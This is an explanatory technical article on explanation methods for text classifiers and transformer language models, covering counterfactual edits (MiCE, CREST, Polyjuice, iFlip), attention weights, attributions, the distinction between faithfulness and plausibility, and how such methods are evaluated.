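# Counterfactual and attribution explanations for text classifiers and transformer language models: what they show and what they miss

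## What does it mean to explain why a model gave a text its label?

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or one of six news topics. Modern classifiers are neural networks, often with a hundred million parameters or more, and nobody can tell why a text got its label by reading those numbers. Explanation methods are meant to supply the reason afterwards, usually by pointing to words. Counterfactual edits change the text until the label changes. Attention maps display weights that the network computes as it processes the text. Attributions give every word a score. Researchers also apply all three to language models, which write text instead of choosing a label.

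Suppose a classifier labels the review "A superb and moving film" positive. A person asked to explain the label would probably mention "superb" and "moving", but the classifier's output may not depend on those words. Understanding how to check this takes some knowledge of how the classifier works.

### From words to a label

A network computes with numbers, so preprocessing first splits the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (2018) introduced a network of the same name with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Most common words are single tokens, while rarer words consist of several. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "ing". If an explanation method scores tokens, the user must combine the scores for "scroll" and "ing" to get a score for the whole word.

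Each token then receives an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learned in training (768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT). A token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so the network has to represent word order separately. In the simplest scheme that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes, the network also learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the embedding of the token there.

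BERT also puts an extra classification token in front of the text. After the last layer, the vector at that position stands for the text as a whole, and a small output layer turns it into one number per label. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

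Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$. If the review's logits are 3.1 for positive and −0.9 for negative (invented figures), the probability of positive is about 98.2%. To build such a classifier, a developer adds the output layer to a network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, then trains the whole network on labelled examples. Trained this way, the larger BERT reached 94.9% accuracy on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences.

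### What happens in between

BERT is a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed this design for machine translation, and Jurafsky and Martin call it the standard architecture for large language models. The transformer's central operation is attention. Jurafsky and Martin show why it is needed with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" refers to the chicken. If "wide" replaces "tired", "it" refers to the road. A fixed vector for "it" cannot represent both meanings, so the network has to mix in information from other positions.

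The mixing works as follows. From the current vector at each position the network computes three new vectors, each by multiplication with a learned matrix: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$, which gives a single number for how well the two match. It divides these numbers by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key vectors, and passes them through softmax. The result is the attention weight:

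$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The output for position $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$. They divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large inputs push softmax into a region where training hardly makes progress.

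The weights for any one position are positive and sum to one, so we can read them as shares. In the review, the classification token might draw 45% of its mixture from "superb", 25% from "moving", 10% each from "film" and from its own position, and 5% each from "A" and "and". These shares describe only the mixture. The value vectors in it can be long or short, and later steps can amplify or cancel their contributions.

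One such computation is called a head, and a layer contains several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The network joins their outputs and adds the result to the vector already at the position. A further small network then processes each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. After a few layers, the vector at "film" also contains information from the neighbouring words.

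The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If each word of the five-word review is one token, the text has six positions, counting the classification token. Each head then has 36 attention weights, and the whole network has 5,184. A single attention map for a transformer therefore shows either a selection of these weights or an average of them.

A language model that generates text has the same kind of layers, but its output layer produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Since the next token must not influence its own prediction, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, whereas in BERT it can use the whole text. In the practitioner guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026)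 gives typical response times of half a second to five seconds for generation and 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models that return a decision directly, but notes that the gap varies with hardware and model size.

A classifier gives us one choice to explain, among a few labels, while a generated answer of a hundred tokens contains a hundred choices, each among tens of thousands of candidates and each dependent on the ones before it. A language model can also classify text. When a user asks it whether a review is positive or negative, the label is a word that the model generates.

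### Three explanations of one label

A counterfactual edit of the review might read "A dull and lifeless film". *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 66 studies of such edits and states their common goal as an optimisation problem, which is to find the text closest to the original among all those the model gives the desired other label. The edit is valid only if the classifier outputs negative when run on the new text, so the core of the explanation is easy to check. A valid edit shows that its changes together were enough to change the label, but not whether "dull" alone would have been enough or whether a quite different edit would also have worked. Programs that search for edits differ mainly in how they choose which words to replace and what to replace them with.

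Given the shares above, an attention map of the review would shade "superb" darkest and "moving" next. Making the map doesn't require a second run, because the model already computes the attention weights when it produces the label. But the shares have no sign, so "superb" would look just as dark whether it had pushed the output towards positive or negative.

An attribution would assign a number to each word, perhaps +1.6 for "superb", +1.1 for "moving", +0.4 for "film", −0.1 for "and" and 0 for "A". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the task as dividing a single prediction, usually the logit of one label, into contributions from the parts of the input. More elaborate formulas build on two simple measures. A gradient measures how fast the logit changes under a tiny change to a word's embedding. Leave-one-out measures how much removing only that word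 changes the output.

One measure compares the review with a slightly shifted embedding, and the other compares it with a text that has a gap in it. According to Sarpong and Commey, every additive attribution measures the prediction against a reference input, explicitly or implicitly. The invented scores above sum to 3.0. If the method's scores must add up to the difference between the review's logit and the reference's, then the reference text had a positive logit of 0.1, and a different reference would have produced different scores for the same review and model. A score of +1.6 for "superb" doesn't mean that the logit will fall by 1.6 when somebody replaces the word, because the fall also depends on the replacement.

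### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the classifier learned from reviews in which people who liked what they saw tended to write "film" and people who didn't tended to write "movie", and its output now depends on this word alone. If it labels "A superb and moving film" positive, an explanation that highlights "superb" and "moving" will satisfy almost every reader, but it is wrong. The correct explanation highlights "film", even though that looks like a malfunction. Running the classifier on two more sentences would confirm this, because it would label "A superb and moving movie" negative and "A dull and lifeless film" positive.

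Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two terms they take from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They give the example of a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by humans, that produces a plausible explanation for each prediction with no guarantee that it is faithful. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation most dangerous in a court, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

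They use this distinction to argue that evaluators should not measure an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether it is good, a rule that many evaluations break. A person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Users' success at a task is no better as a test, which they illustrate with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words, and they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

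The argument is conceptual, since the paper is an opinion piece and reports no experiment, but it seems hard to refute. It still allows people to take part in an evaluation. Researchers can show them an input and an explanation, ask them to predict the model's output, and compare their predictions with its actual output. The score then doesn't depend directly on which explanations people prefer. Jacovi and Goldberg mention this procedure as one way to measure how closely an explanation matches a model's decisions.

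What remains unclear is the phrase "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg concede that no standard definition exists, and they find three assumptions at work in the tests that researchers use in its place:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method then fails if it explains two such models differently.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method then fails if its explanations change sharply between near-identical texts with the same label.
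- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. Erasing the words with the highest scores should then change the output, and erasing those with the lowest should not.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and return the same list, which contradicts the first assumption. The third fails even for common phrases such as "not bad", where neither word has a fixed contribution of its own. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions so that readers can see which ones a given test depends on, without endorsing them. The debate over attention weights had already begun when they wrote, and they describe one side as relying on the second assumption and its critics as relying more on the first.

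They also object to the yes-or-no form of the question. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so every method will depart from what the model did on some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both definitions and the graded view, and it requires that a check on an explanation be capable of refuting it. One example of failure in that paper is a method whose output stays the same when the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones, since that output cannot show what the model learned.

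### Why this label and not that one

A question about why a text got its label nearly always implies a comparison with a second label. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) takes this idea from a long line of work in philosophy and cognitive science, which found that people explain why one thing happened instead of another. The paper gives the example of where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is "the drawer". It is not "on the bed" because a pillow case there is in use, and it is not "in the laundry hamper" because the ones there are dirty. The reason for answering "the drawer" depends on which alternative it is compared with.

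The contrast label is the other output the questioner has in mind. When the only labels are positive and negative, the contrast label for our review is negative, and nobody needs to mention it. But suppose the classifier awards one to five stars and gives the review five. The edit "A good and moving film" may explain why it did not give four, while explaining why it did not give one may take "A dull and lifeless film". When no user is there to choose the contrast label, Ross and colleagues use the label with the second-highest probability, a sensible default that will sometimes miss what a user wanted to know.

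Ross and colleagues complain that highlighted words leave the contrast open, and the softmax formula bears them out. Dividing one probability by another gives

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{z_a - z_b}$$

so the choice between two labels depends only on the difference between their logits. Imagine that the word "film" raises the logits for positive and negative by 1 each, because it marks the text as a review of some sort. An attribution computed on the positive logit gives "film" a score of +1. Its effect on the probability of positive is nil: 98.2% with the word and 98.2% without it. The remedy is to score the difference between the two logits, which any method that can score one logit can also do, provided that someone has first said which other label is meant. For a generated word that is a real decision. A language model that writes "superb" had "good", "fine", "dull" and thousands of other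 tokens available at the same point, and the words in the prompt that favoured "superb" over "good" need not be the ones that favoured it over "dull".

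## How are small edits that flip a prediction found?

People can write counterfactual edits by hand. In a 2019 project that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, people took four to five minutes to write and check each edit, at a cost of about 80 cents. A program that writes the edits instead needs an exact definition of the edit it should find.

### The definition

Let $x$ be the original text, $f$ the classifier, $y'$ the contrast label and $d$ a measure of distance between two texts. In symbols, the survey's goal of finding the nearest text with the contrast label is

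$$\underset{c}{\arg\min}\; d(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) = y'$$

If the questioner has no particular contrast label in mind, the condition loosens to $f(c) \neq f(x)$.

*A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) places two further conditions on the edited text. It must belong to the same domain as the original, so an edited film review must still be a film review. The classifier's probability for the contrast label must also exceed a threshold $\tau$. An edit that raises the probability of "negative" to 0.51 meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.9.

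The answer depends heavily on the distance measure $d$. The usual choice is word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the original. Going from "A superb and moving film" to "A dull and lifeless film" takes two substitutions in five words, a distance of 0.4. Other measures compare the grammatical structure of the two texts, or use a separate network to turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors. The choice matters because an edit can change few words but greatly change the meaning, as when one of Gilo and Markovitch's edits replaces one word in seven to turn "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" into "this beautifully animated epic is never entertaining".

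"Minimal" can also mean, more strictly, that no part of the edit would have flipped the label by itself. Ross and colleagues raise this as a goal for later work. If the classifier already labels "A dull and moving film" negative, then also changing "moving" to "lifeless" was unnecessary. An edit can pass this test without being the nearest one, because it may need all three of its changes to flip the label when changing a single different word would also have flipped it.

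The definition doesn't require a fixed list of labels. *CoCoGEC* (2026) adapts it to grammar-correction programs, which output a corrected sentence. Here an edit succeeds if the program then makes only some of its original corrections, and the edit must not introduce new errors.

### Why text is harder to search than a table

Researchers first posed this problem for tables of numbers. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application that lists income, debts and age. A program can raise the income slightly, rerun the model and check whether the probability of approval went up. Because the inputs are numbers, the program can change them in small steps, and the gradient shows which direction raises that probability.

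Words can't be changed in small numerical steps, the way 30,000 can be raised to 31,000, so there is no word just slightly more negative than "superb". The number of possible edits also grows very fast with the number of tokens changed. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 230-token review has about 6.9 million variants that differ in one token and about 24 trillion that differ in two, and most of these variants are not English.

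One way round this is to fold the condition into a single quantity that a program can reduce by gradient descent:

$$\mathcal{L} = d(x, c) + \lambda\, \ell(f(c), y')$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the contrast label, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters relative to staying close to $x$. Descent works on embeddings and usually ends at points that don't match any word's embedding. It also needs many runs of the model for every input. Some researchers therefore use this kind of loss to train a text generator once, on many examples, so that it can then write each edit in one go. According to Wang and colleagues, users cannot control which words such a generator changes, and it may work badly on some kinds of sentence because it was trained to keep the average loss low.

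Most methods split the task in two: they choose which words to change, then choose the replacements. Gradients can help with both. Let $g_i$ be the gradient, with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of the word at position $i$, of the contrast label's logit minus the original label's logit. Replacing that word with one whose embedding is $e'$ changes the difference by roughly

$$(e' - e_i) \cdot g_i$$

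A single backward pass gives $g_i$ for every position, so a program can rank every possible substitution with simple arithmetic. The estimate is accurate only for changes much smaller than a substitution, so the program still has to run the classifier on the best candidates. The formula also doesn't ensure that the edited sentence is grammatical.

Other substitution methods take their candidates from a dictionary of antonyms, which works for sentiment but not for turning a sports story into a business story. Another difficulty is that two substitutions may flip a label together when neither does alone. According to the survey, Fern and Pope's 2021 method picks a few candidate replacements for each word, then uses Shapley values to help search over combinations. A Shapley value is the average effect of one change over the different sets of other changes that could accompany it.

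### MiCE

MiCE, a program built by Ross and colleagues, uses a second network, called the editor, to write the replacements. The editor is T5, a language model that had already learned to fill gaps in text. MiCE never alters the classifier it explains. Ross and colleagues applied it to three classifiers, all based on RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT. One labelled reviews from the film website IMDB positive or negative, one sorted newsgroup posts into six topics, and one answered multiple-choice questions from RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exercises.

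MiCE first trains the editor further so that its output depends on the label. For each training text, it computes the gradient of the label's logit with respect to every token's embedding and scores the token by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. It then masks the highest-scoring tokens, between 20% and 55% of the text, and merges neighbouring ones into a single gap. It puts the label in front of the masked text and trains the editor to restore the missing words. For our review, the editor might receive the label "positive" followed by "A ___ and ___ film", and learn to fill the gaps with "superb" and "moving".

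To explain a label, MiCE searches as follows.

1. It scores the tokens of the input by gradient, as before, and masks a certain share of them.
2. It writes the contrast label in front, so the editor now receives "negative" with "A ___ and ___ film". The editor fills the gaps 15 times, each time with some randomness. A gap can take more or fewer words than it held before.
3. It runs the classifier on all 15 texts. If one of them gets the contrast label, a smaller share of masked tokens may be enough, and if none does, the share has to grow. This is a binary search, and MiCE tries four shares between 0% and 55%.
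4. If it still has no valid edit, it keeps the three texts with the highest probability of the contrast label and starts again from those, for at most three rounds. Keeping a few of the best candidates at each step is known as beam search.

The table gives the flip rate for each task, followed by the average share of words changed. The second and third rows show the results after Ross and colleagues weakened the editor.

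| | IMDB | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100%; 17.3% | 99.2%; 26.1% | 91.5%; 33.1% |
| Editor trained with random masking | 100%; 25.7% | 96.8%; 37.8% | 79.9%; 44.0% |
| Editor with no further training | 99.5%; 36.0% | 94.1%; 41.8% | not reported |

The flip rate on film reviews is almost useless for judging the method's quality, since even an editor with no training on labels flipped 99.5% of them. When up to 55% of the text can be rewritten and the search makes dozens of attempts, some version will nearly always get the other label. Training the editor on labels makes the edits smaller, and putting the label in front of the text matters just as much for this. Leaving it out of both the training and the search raised the share of changed words on IMDB from 17.3% to 36.9%, while the flip rate was still 99.4%.

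Even a 17.3% change means about 35 changed words in a 200-word review, and the reader has to work out which of them mattered. RACE was harder, with no valid edit for about one question in twelve, and the average edit rewrote a third of the passage. On all three tasks, the edited texts were about as fluent as the originals, measured by how predictable they were to a separate language model.

The search requires a lot of computation. Every round after the first involves up to 180 generated texts, 180 runs of the classifier and three gradient computations. Editing an average IMDB review took about 15 seconds. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that these computational demands prevent them from finding strictly minimal edits, so a smaller edit than the one MiCE finds may exist.

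### A rating outweighs a review

One IMDB review praises a wartime film for its characters and its "outstanding acting abilities", calls it fun and stylised, and ends with "7/10". The classifier labelled the review positive. When MiCE changed only the rating, from "7/10" to "4/10", the label became negative.

To check whether a single case reflected a wider pattern, Ross and colleagues took 5,000 edits and analysed the 902 that changed no more than 5% of the words. For each token, they compared how often MiCE removed or inserted it with how often it occurs in the reviews. When the contrast label was negative, the tokens MiCE removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable", and "1" and "4" were among the five it inserted most disproportionately. When the contrast label was positive, "4/10" was the token it removed most disproportionately, and "10" was among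 those it inserted disproportionately. Ross and colleagues conclude that the classifier may ignore the content of a review that includes a score.

I think this is good evidence that the classifier uses ratings heavily, but weaker evidence about how often ratings determine the label. The 902 edits are the smallest 18%, so they come from reviews where changing a few tokens could flip the label. The editor had also learned from the same reviews that high scores go with "positive", so it would tend to write numbers into the gaps regardless of how the classifier used them. But that tendency cannot explain why the classifier changed its label each time.

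Edits can also help explain individual mistakes. In a RACE passage, a man named Mark thanks the pilot after a frightening flight for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. Asked how often Mark went up in the plane, the classifier answered "twice". With the correct answer, "only once", as its target, MiCE changed the prediction by rewriting the joke so that Mark no longer speaks of two trips. A developer can see from this edit which sentences misled the classifier, and may suspect that it has trouble with jokes in general, but one edit isn't enough to confirm that.

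Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits from an earlier project, which had asked people to edit IMDB reviews so that their true label changed. They used the 76 reviews for which the human edit also flipped their classifier. The human edits were slightly smaller, changing 14.9% of the words against 17.9% for MiCE. On average, MiCE altered only 29.8% of the tokens that the human had altered. Altering about 18% of the tokens at random would be expected to hit roughly 18% of the human's, so the overlap is above chance but still low.

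Ross and colleagues point out that the human edits and MiCE's edits need not match, because people were trying to change the review's meaning, while MiCE is designed to change the classifier's output. Both kinds of edit flipped the classifier's prediction on these 76 reviews, so the same label often had at least two different edits to explain it.

### Choosing the words without a search

Much of MiCE's computation goes into finding how much of the text to mask. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) replaces that search with a rationaliser, a model trained to choose which words to mask. The rationaliser has two parts, trained together. The first selects words up to a fixed share of the text, say 30%, and the second classifies the text from those words alone. Training therefore favours words that are enough to predict the label. CREST then masks the selected words, and an editor trained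 much like MiCE's fills the gaps, given the contrast label.

CREST doesn't need to run a classifier repeatedly, but that also leaves its edits unchecked. When Treviso and colleagues tested edited IMDB reviews with an independent classifier, it assigned the intended label to 75.8% of them when CREST had masked 30% of the words and to 93.2% when it had masked half. With half the words masked, the average distance from the original was 0.66, which is closer to writing a new review than to editing the old one. Discarding edits that CREST's own classifier did not give the intended label raised the two percentages to 86.4% and 97.4%.

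These percentages are not comparable with MiCE's flip rates because they come from an independent classifier, which tests whether the new text reads as negative in general. A developer who wants extra training examples needs that test, but explaining a label requires running the classifier that assigned it. CREST masks the words that its own rationaliser relies on, and another classifier may rely on different ones.

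### A search that works for any classifier

Both the gradient formula and MiCE need access to the classifier's internals. Gilo and Markovitch's method needs only the probabilities the classifier returns. It starts from the original text and searches through texts, making one small modification at each step, until it reaches one with the contrast label.

The program can delete a word, or mask one and let a language model trained on texts with the contrast label suggest a replacement. It can also insert a mask between two words for the model to fill, or swap a word for one of the ten words of the same part of speech that are most typical of the contrast label. Without this swap, the average distance rose from 0.269 to 0.464 on plot summaries labelled by genre, whereas leaving out a dictionary of antonyms made no significant difference. The program uses a separate language model to discard any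 text that is much less plausible than the original.

At each point the program continues from the text with the lowest score

$$(1 - w)\, d(x, c) + w \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{\tau - p}{\tau}\right)$$

where $p$ is the classifier's probability for the contrast label. The first term is the distance already travelled, and the second estimates how far there is still to go. Take a threshold of 0.5 and two unfinished edits of our five-word review. One has changed a single word and brought the probability of "negative" to 10%, so its terms are 0.2 and 0.8. The other has changed two words and reached 40%, which gives 0.4 and 0.2. With $w = 1$ only the second term counts, and the program continues from the two-word edit. With $w = 1/8$ the scores are 0.275 and 0.375, and it prefers the one-word edit.

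The program starts with $w = 1$, which quickly produces a valid edit, and halves $w in each later pass to look for closer ones. A user can stop it at any time and take the best edit so far. It can always return something valid because, before searching, it looks up the nearest training text that already has the contrast label. This guarantee is somewhat weak, since that text may be a completely different review.

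The same program worked with three older kinds of classifier without using gradients, which some of them lack, and a user can change the distance measure without retraining anything. Gilo and Markovitch let it call its language models up to 2,000 times per text. With that limit, its edits were closer to the original than MiCE's on most measures, though MiCE changed fewer words in Yelp and Amazon reviews.

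### Generators that never see the classifier

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates varied rewrites of a sentence, and users then pick the ones they need. Unlike all the programs described so far, it is designed to work without a classifier's estimate of which words matter. Its generator is a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that Wu and colleagues trained further on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences.

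Users steer it with eight control codes, each naming a type of change. Given "A dog is embraced by the woman", the code "lexical" replaced "embraced" with "attacked", "quantifier" changed one dog to three, "shuffle" swapped the dog and the woman, and "insert" added "little" before "woman". The other codes are for a negation, a deletion, a new phrase or a new sentence structure.

Polyjuice learned the codes from its training pairs. Software compared the grammar of the two sentences in each pair and assigned the code that described the change. If there were several changes, it chose the one that altered the meaning most. Each training text then consisted of the original sentence, the code, the new sentence with blanks in it, and the words that fill the blanks. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, a user can supply only the sentence and let Polyjuice generate the rest,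 add the code, or add both the code and the positions of the blanks. For the blank in "It is ___ great for kids", models trained without codes produced words like "also". With Polyjuice, a user can specify the negation code to get "not".

Polyjuice has no code for making a classifier predict "negative". When people labelled its rewrites for three tasks, 40% to 63% of them, depending on the task, still had the original's true label. To explain a classifier, someone has to run it on each rewrite and keep those that change its output. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether Polyjuice's output counts as an explanation of the classifier, because the classifier only filters the rewrites.

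I think the objection is too strong when applied to validity, because a rewrite that flips the label is valid whichever program wrote it. The objection is stronger against any claim that the edit is minimal, because Polyjuice never looked for the smallest change that would flip this classifier. Polyjuice is also limited by its need for training pairs, which, *TIGTEC* (2023) objects, do not exist for every classification task. *AutoCAD* (2022) adds that people still have to label the rewrites before anyone can use them as training data.

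Wu and colleagues keep rewrites that leave the output unchanged because these can reveal sentences the classifier misreads. In their example, a classifier labels "It is great for kids" positive, and an attribution marks "great" and "kids" as important. Yet the label remains positive for "It is scary for kids" and for "It is great for no one". A program that returns only successful flips would have discarded both rewrites and missed these errors.

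### Asking a language model for the edit

Today's language models can rewrite a sentence on request, without training pairs or control codes. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sentence, its true sentiment, an instruction to make the "minimal necessary change" that flips the sentiment, and one example, in which "I love this movie" becomes "I dislike this movie". With other prompts, the model first lists the words that carry the sentiment and then replaces them.

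A language model that receives such a prompt has no access to the classifier, so, like Polyjuice, it writes edits that ought to flip the label but may not. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) measured how often such edits change the prediction of a BERT classifier. A single prompt to LLaMA 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, flipped the label for 92.4% of film reviews but only 41.6% of news articles sorted into four topics. In the third task, the label stated whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and rewriting the first sentence flipped the label for 40.2% of the pairs.

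iFlip puts the classifier back into the process. The language model writes an edit, BERT labels it, and if the label is wrong the language model gets another try, with some feedback on the last one. The feedback can be BERT's probability for its label, a list of the words that an attribution method scored highest, or a written critique by the language model itself. With written critiques, LLaMA 3.3 reached 99.6% on film reviews, 90.0% on news and 56.6% on the sentence pairs. The news edits strayed further from the originals: on a scale where identical texts score 1, average similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.53. The published flip rate also counts a change to any other label, so for news some of the flips may have landed on a topic nobody asked for.

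The paper lists pointing out important words as one of three essential ingredients, but its own tests make me doubt that. With a single prompt, OLMo 2, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, flipped BERT's label on 30.8% of the news articles. Letting it retry until the label changed, without feedback, raised that to 74.2%. Adding feedback that named randomly chosen words gave 79.4%, and feedback that named the most important words according to SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gave 80.2%. Most of the improvement seems to come from checking and trying again. Pointing to important rather than unimportant words raised the flip rate by about 1% on average, although it reduced the amount of editing by 11%.

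Stopping once an edit was valid was more important, because some valid edits became invalid when the program kept refining them. MiCE used the same basic search structure five years earlier, but with a gap-filling editor instead of the language model and a classifier that ranks the candidates as well as accepting or rejecting them.

In all of these experiments, one model writes the edits and another classifies the text. A language model can also classify a text and then write the edit that would have changed its answer, but this creates other problems.

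### Edits that explain and edits that deceive

Small edits that flip a classifier's output resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong, such as a spam message reworded to get past a filter. The methods for finding them overlap a great deal, and the gradient formula for ranking substitutions works for both. However, an adversarial example must keep its true label, since otherwise the classifier would be right to change its output. A counterfactual edit can change the true label, as in "A dull and lifeless film", which really is a negative review. Gilo and Markovitch also note that an explanation has to be plausible and readable, while an adversarial example need not be either.

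Treviso and colleagues' comparison included PWWS, an adversarial method that replaces words with synonyms. Only 28.1% of its edited film reviews counted as valid counterfactuals under their independent classifier, compared with 72.1% for MiCE. A low rate is expected, because PWWS edits are designed to preserve meaning.

Some definitions also require a counterfactual edit to change the true label. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021), on classifiers of computer programs, includes this requirement but acknowledges that no algorithm can enforce it without access to the true label. A search that uses only the classifier's output cannot distinguish edits that change the true label from edits that change only the prediction. Changing 7/10 to 4/10 in the review is a valid counterfactual edit, but it is also an adversarial example for anyone who still considers the review positive.

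This ambiguity can help reveal classifier errors. If two texts have the same true label but the classifier labels them differently, it must be wrong about at least one. In the experiments on code, edits that flipped the prediction but made no sense to a programmer tended to occur where the original prediction was wrong.

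## What does an edit that flips the prediction tell us, and what does it leave out?

A valid edit proves only that the classifier gives the original text one label and the edited text another, so the words left unchanged were not enough to keep the old label. For example, when MiCE changed 7/10 to 4/10 in a review, the classifier labeled the review negative despite the praise that remained.

A flipped prediction does not by itself show that the review was labelled positive because of the 7/10. A substitution removes one thing and adds another, and either change could have flipped the label. Suppose the classifier labels "A superb and moving film" positive and "A dull and moving film" negative. "Superb" may have supported the positive label, or it may have had no effect and "dull" may have outweighed the rest of the sentence. Running the classifier on "A moving film" helps to separate the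 two, because if the label stays positive, the classifier didn't need "superb". Long edits quickly become impractical to check this way. An edit with 35 changed words, typical of MiCE on a 200-word film review, can be partly undone in about 34 billion ways ($2^{35}$), and most of the resulting texts would not be English.

### Valid, small and natural

Short edits that read like ordinary writing are the easiest to learn from, but a generator designed to produce them may fail to flip the label. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) measured this conflict for five methods on BERT classifiers. They used 1,000 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 1,000 question-sentence pairs from QNLI, labeled by whether the sentence contains the answer.

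HotFlip, an adversarial method, uses gradients to rank all the tokens in the vocabulary as substitutes. CLOSS, the method by Fern and Pope, considers only substitutes that a gap-filling language model scores as plausible. Both could change at most 30% of the tokens. Polyjuice and GPT-4 Turbo wrote their edits without using the classifier. GPT-4 Turbo followed one of two sets of instructions, called FIZLE. In the naive version it writes an edit directly, while in the guided version it first lists the important words and then changes as few of them as it can.

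McAleese and Keane measured smallness as one minus the normalised Levenshtein distance, so that an unchanged text scores 1. For naturalness they used the perplexity of the edited text under GPT-2:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the text was as hard for GPT-2 to predict, on average, as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity indicates more natural text.

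| | SST-2 flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

The conflict is clearest in the last two rows. On QNLI, the same language model made smaller edits under the guided instructions, but its flip rate fell from 42% to 26%. The three aims don't always conflict, though. CLOSS did better than HotFlip on all three measures on QNLI, even though it had fewer substitutes to choose from.

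McAleese and Keane suggest that GPT-4 Turbo did badly on QNLI because it isn't always possible to tell which tokens matter to a classifier without seeing its gradients. That may be part of the reason, but CLOSS also tests many candidate edits on the classifier, whereas FIZLE writes its edit without feedback. In the iFlip experiments, retrying alone, without gradients, more than doubled a language model's flip rate on news articles. Giving every method the same number of attempts would better show how much gradients contribute.

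The perplexity figures also need careful interpretation. Polyjuice has the lowest median on film reviews, but 65% of its rewrites there didn't flip the label, and the median appears to include them. McAleese and Keane also point out that a language model can lower perplexity by rewriting more of the sentence, so a generator can score well on naturalness while keeping little of the text it should explain. And perplexity under GPT-2 measures only how likely the words are to follow one another, whereas McAleese and Keane define a plausible edit as one that is realistic and resembles the classifier's training data. "The central bank raised interest rates to encourage borrowing" is fluent English, but an economist would reject it as an edit of a real policy statement because higher rates discourage borrowing.

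### Many edits for one label

Even a perfect generator would have to choose among edits. Imagine a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains at least seven words of praise, and a review that contains ten. Replacing any four of them with neutral words leaves six and flips the label, while replacing three does not. There are

$$\binom{10}{4} = 210$$

ways to pick the four words, and all 210 edits are equally small. Each is also minimal in the strict sense, since no part of it would have been enough. A reader who sees one of them learns that four particular words mattered and may conclude that the other six did not. The actual rule, a count with a threshold, doesn't appear in any single edit.

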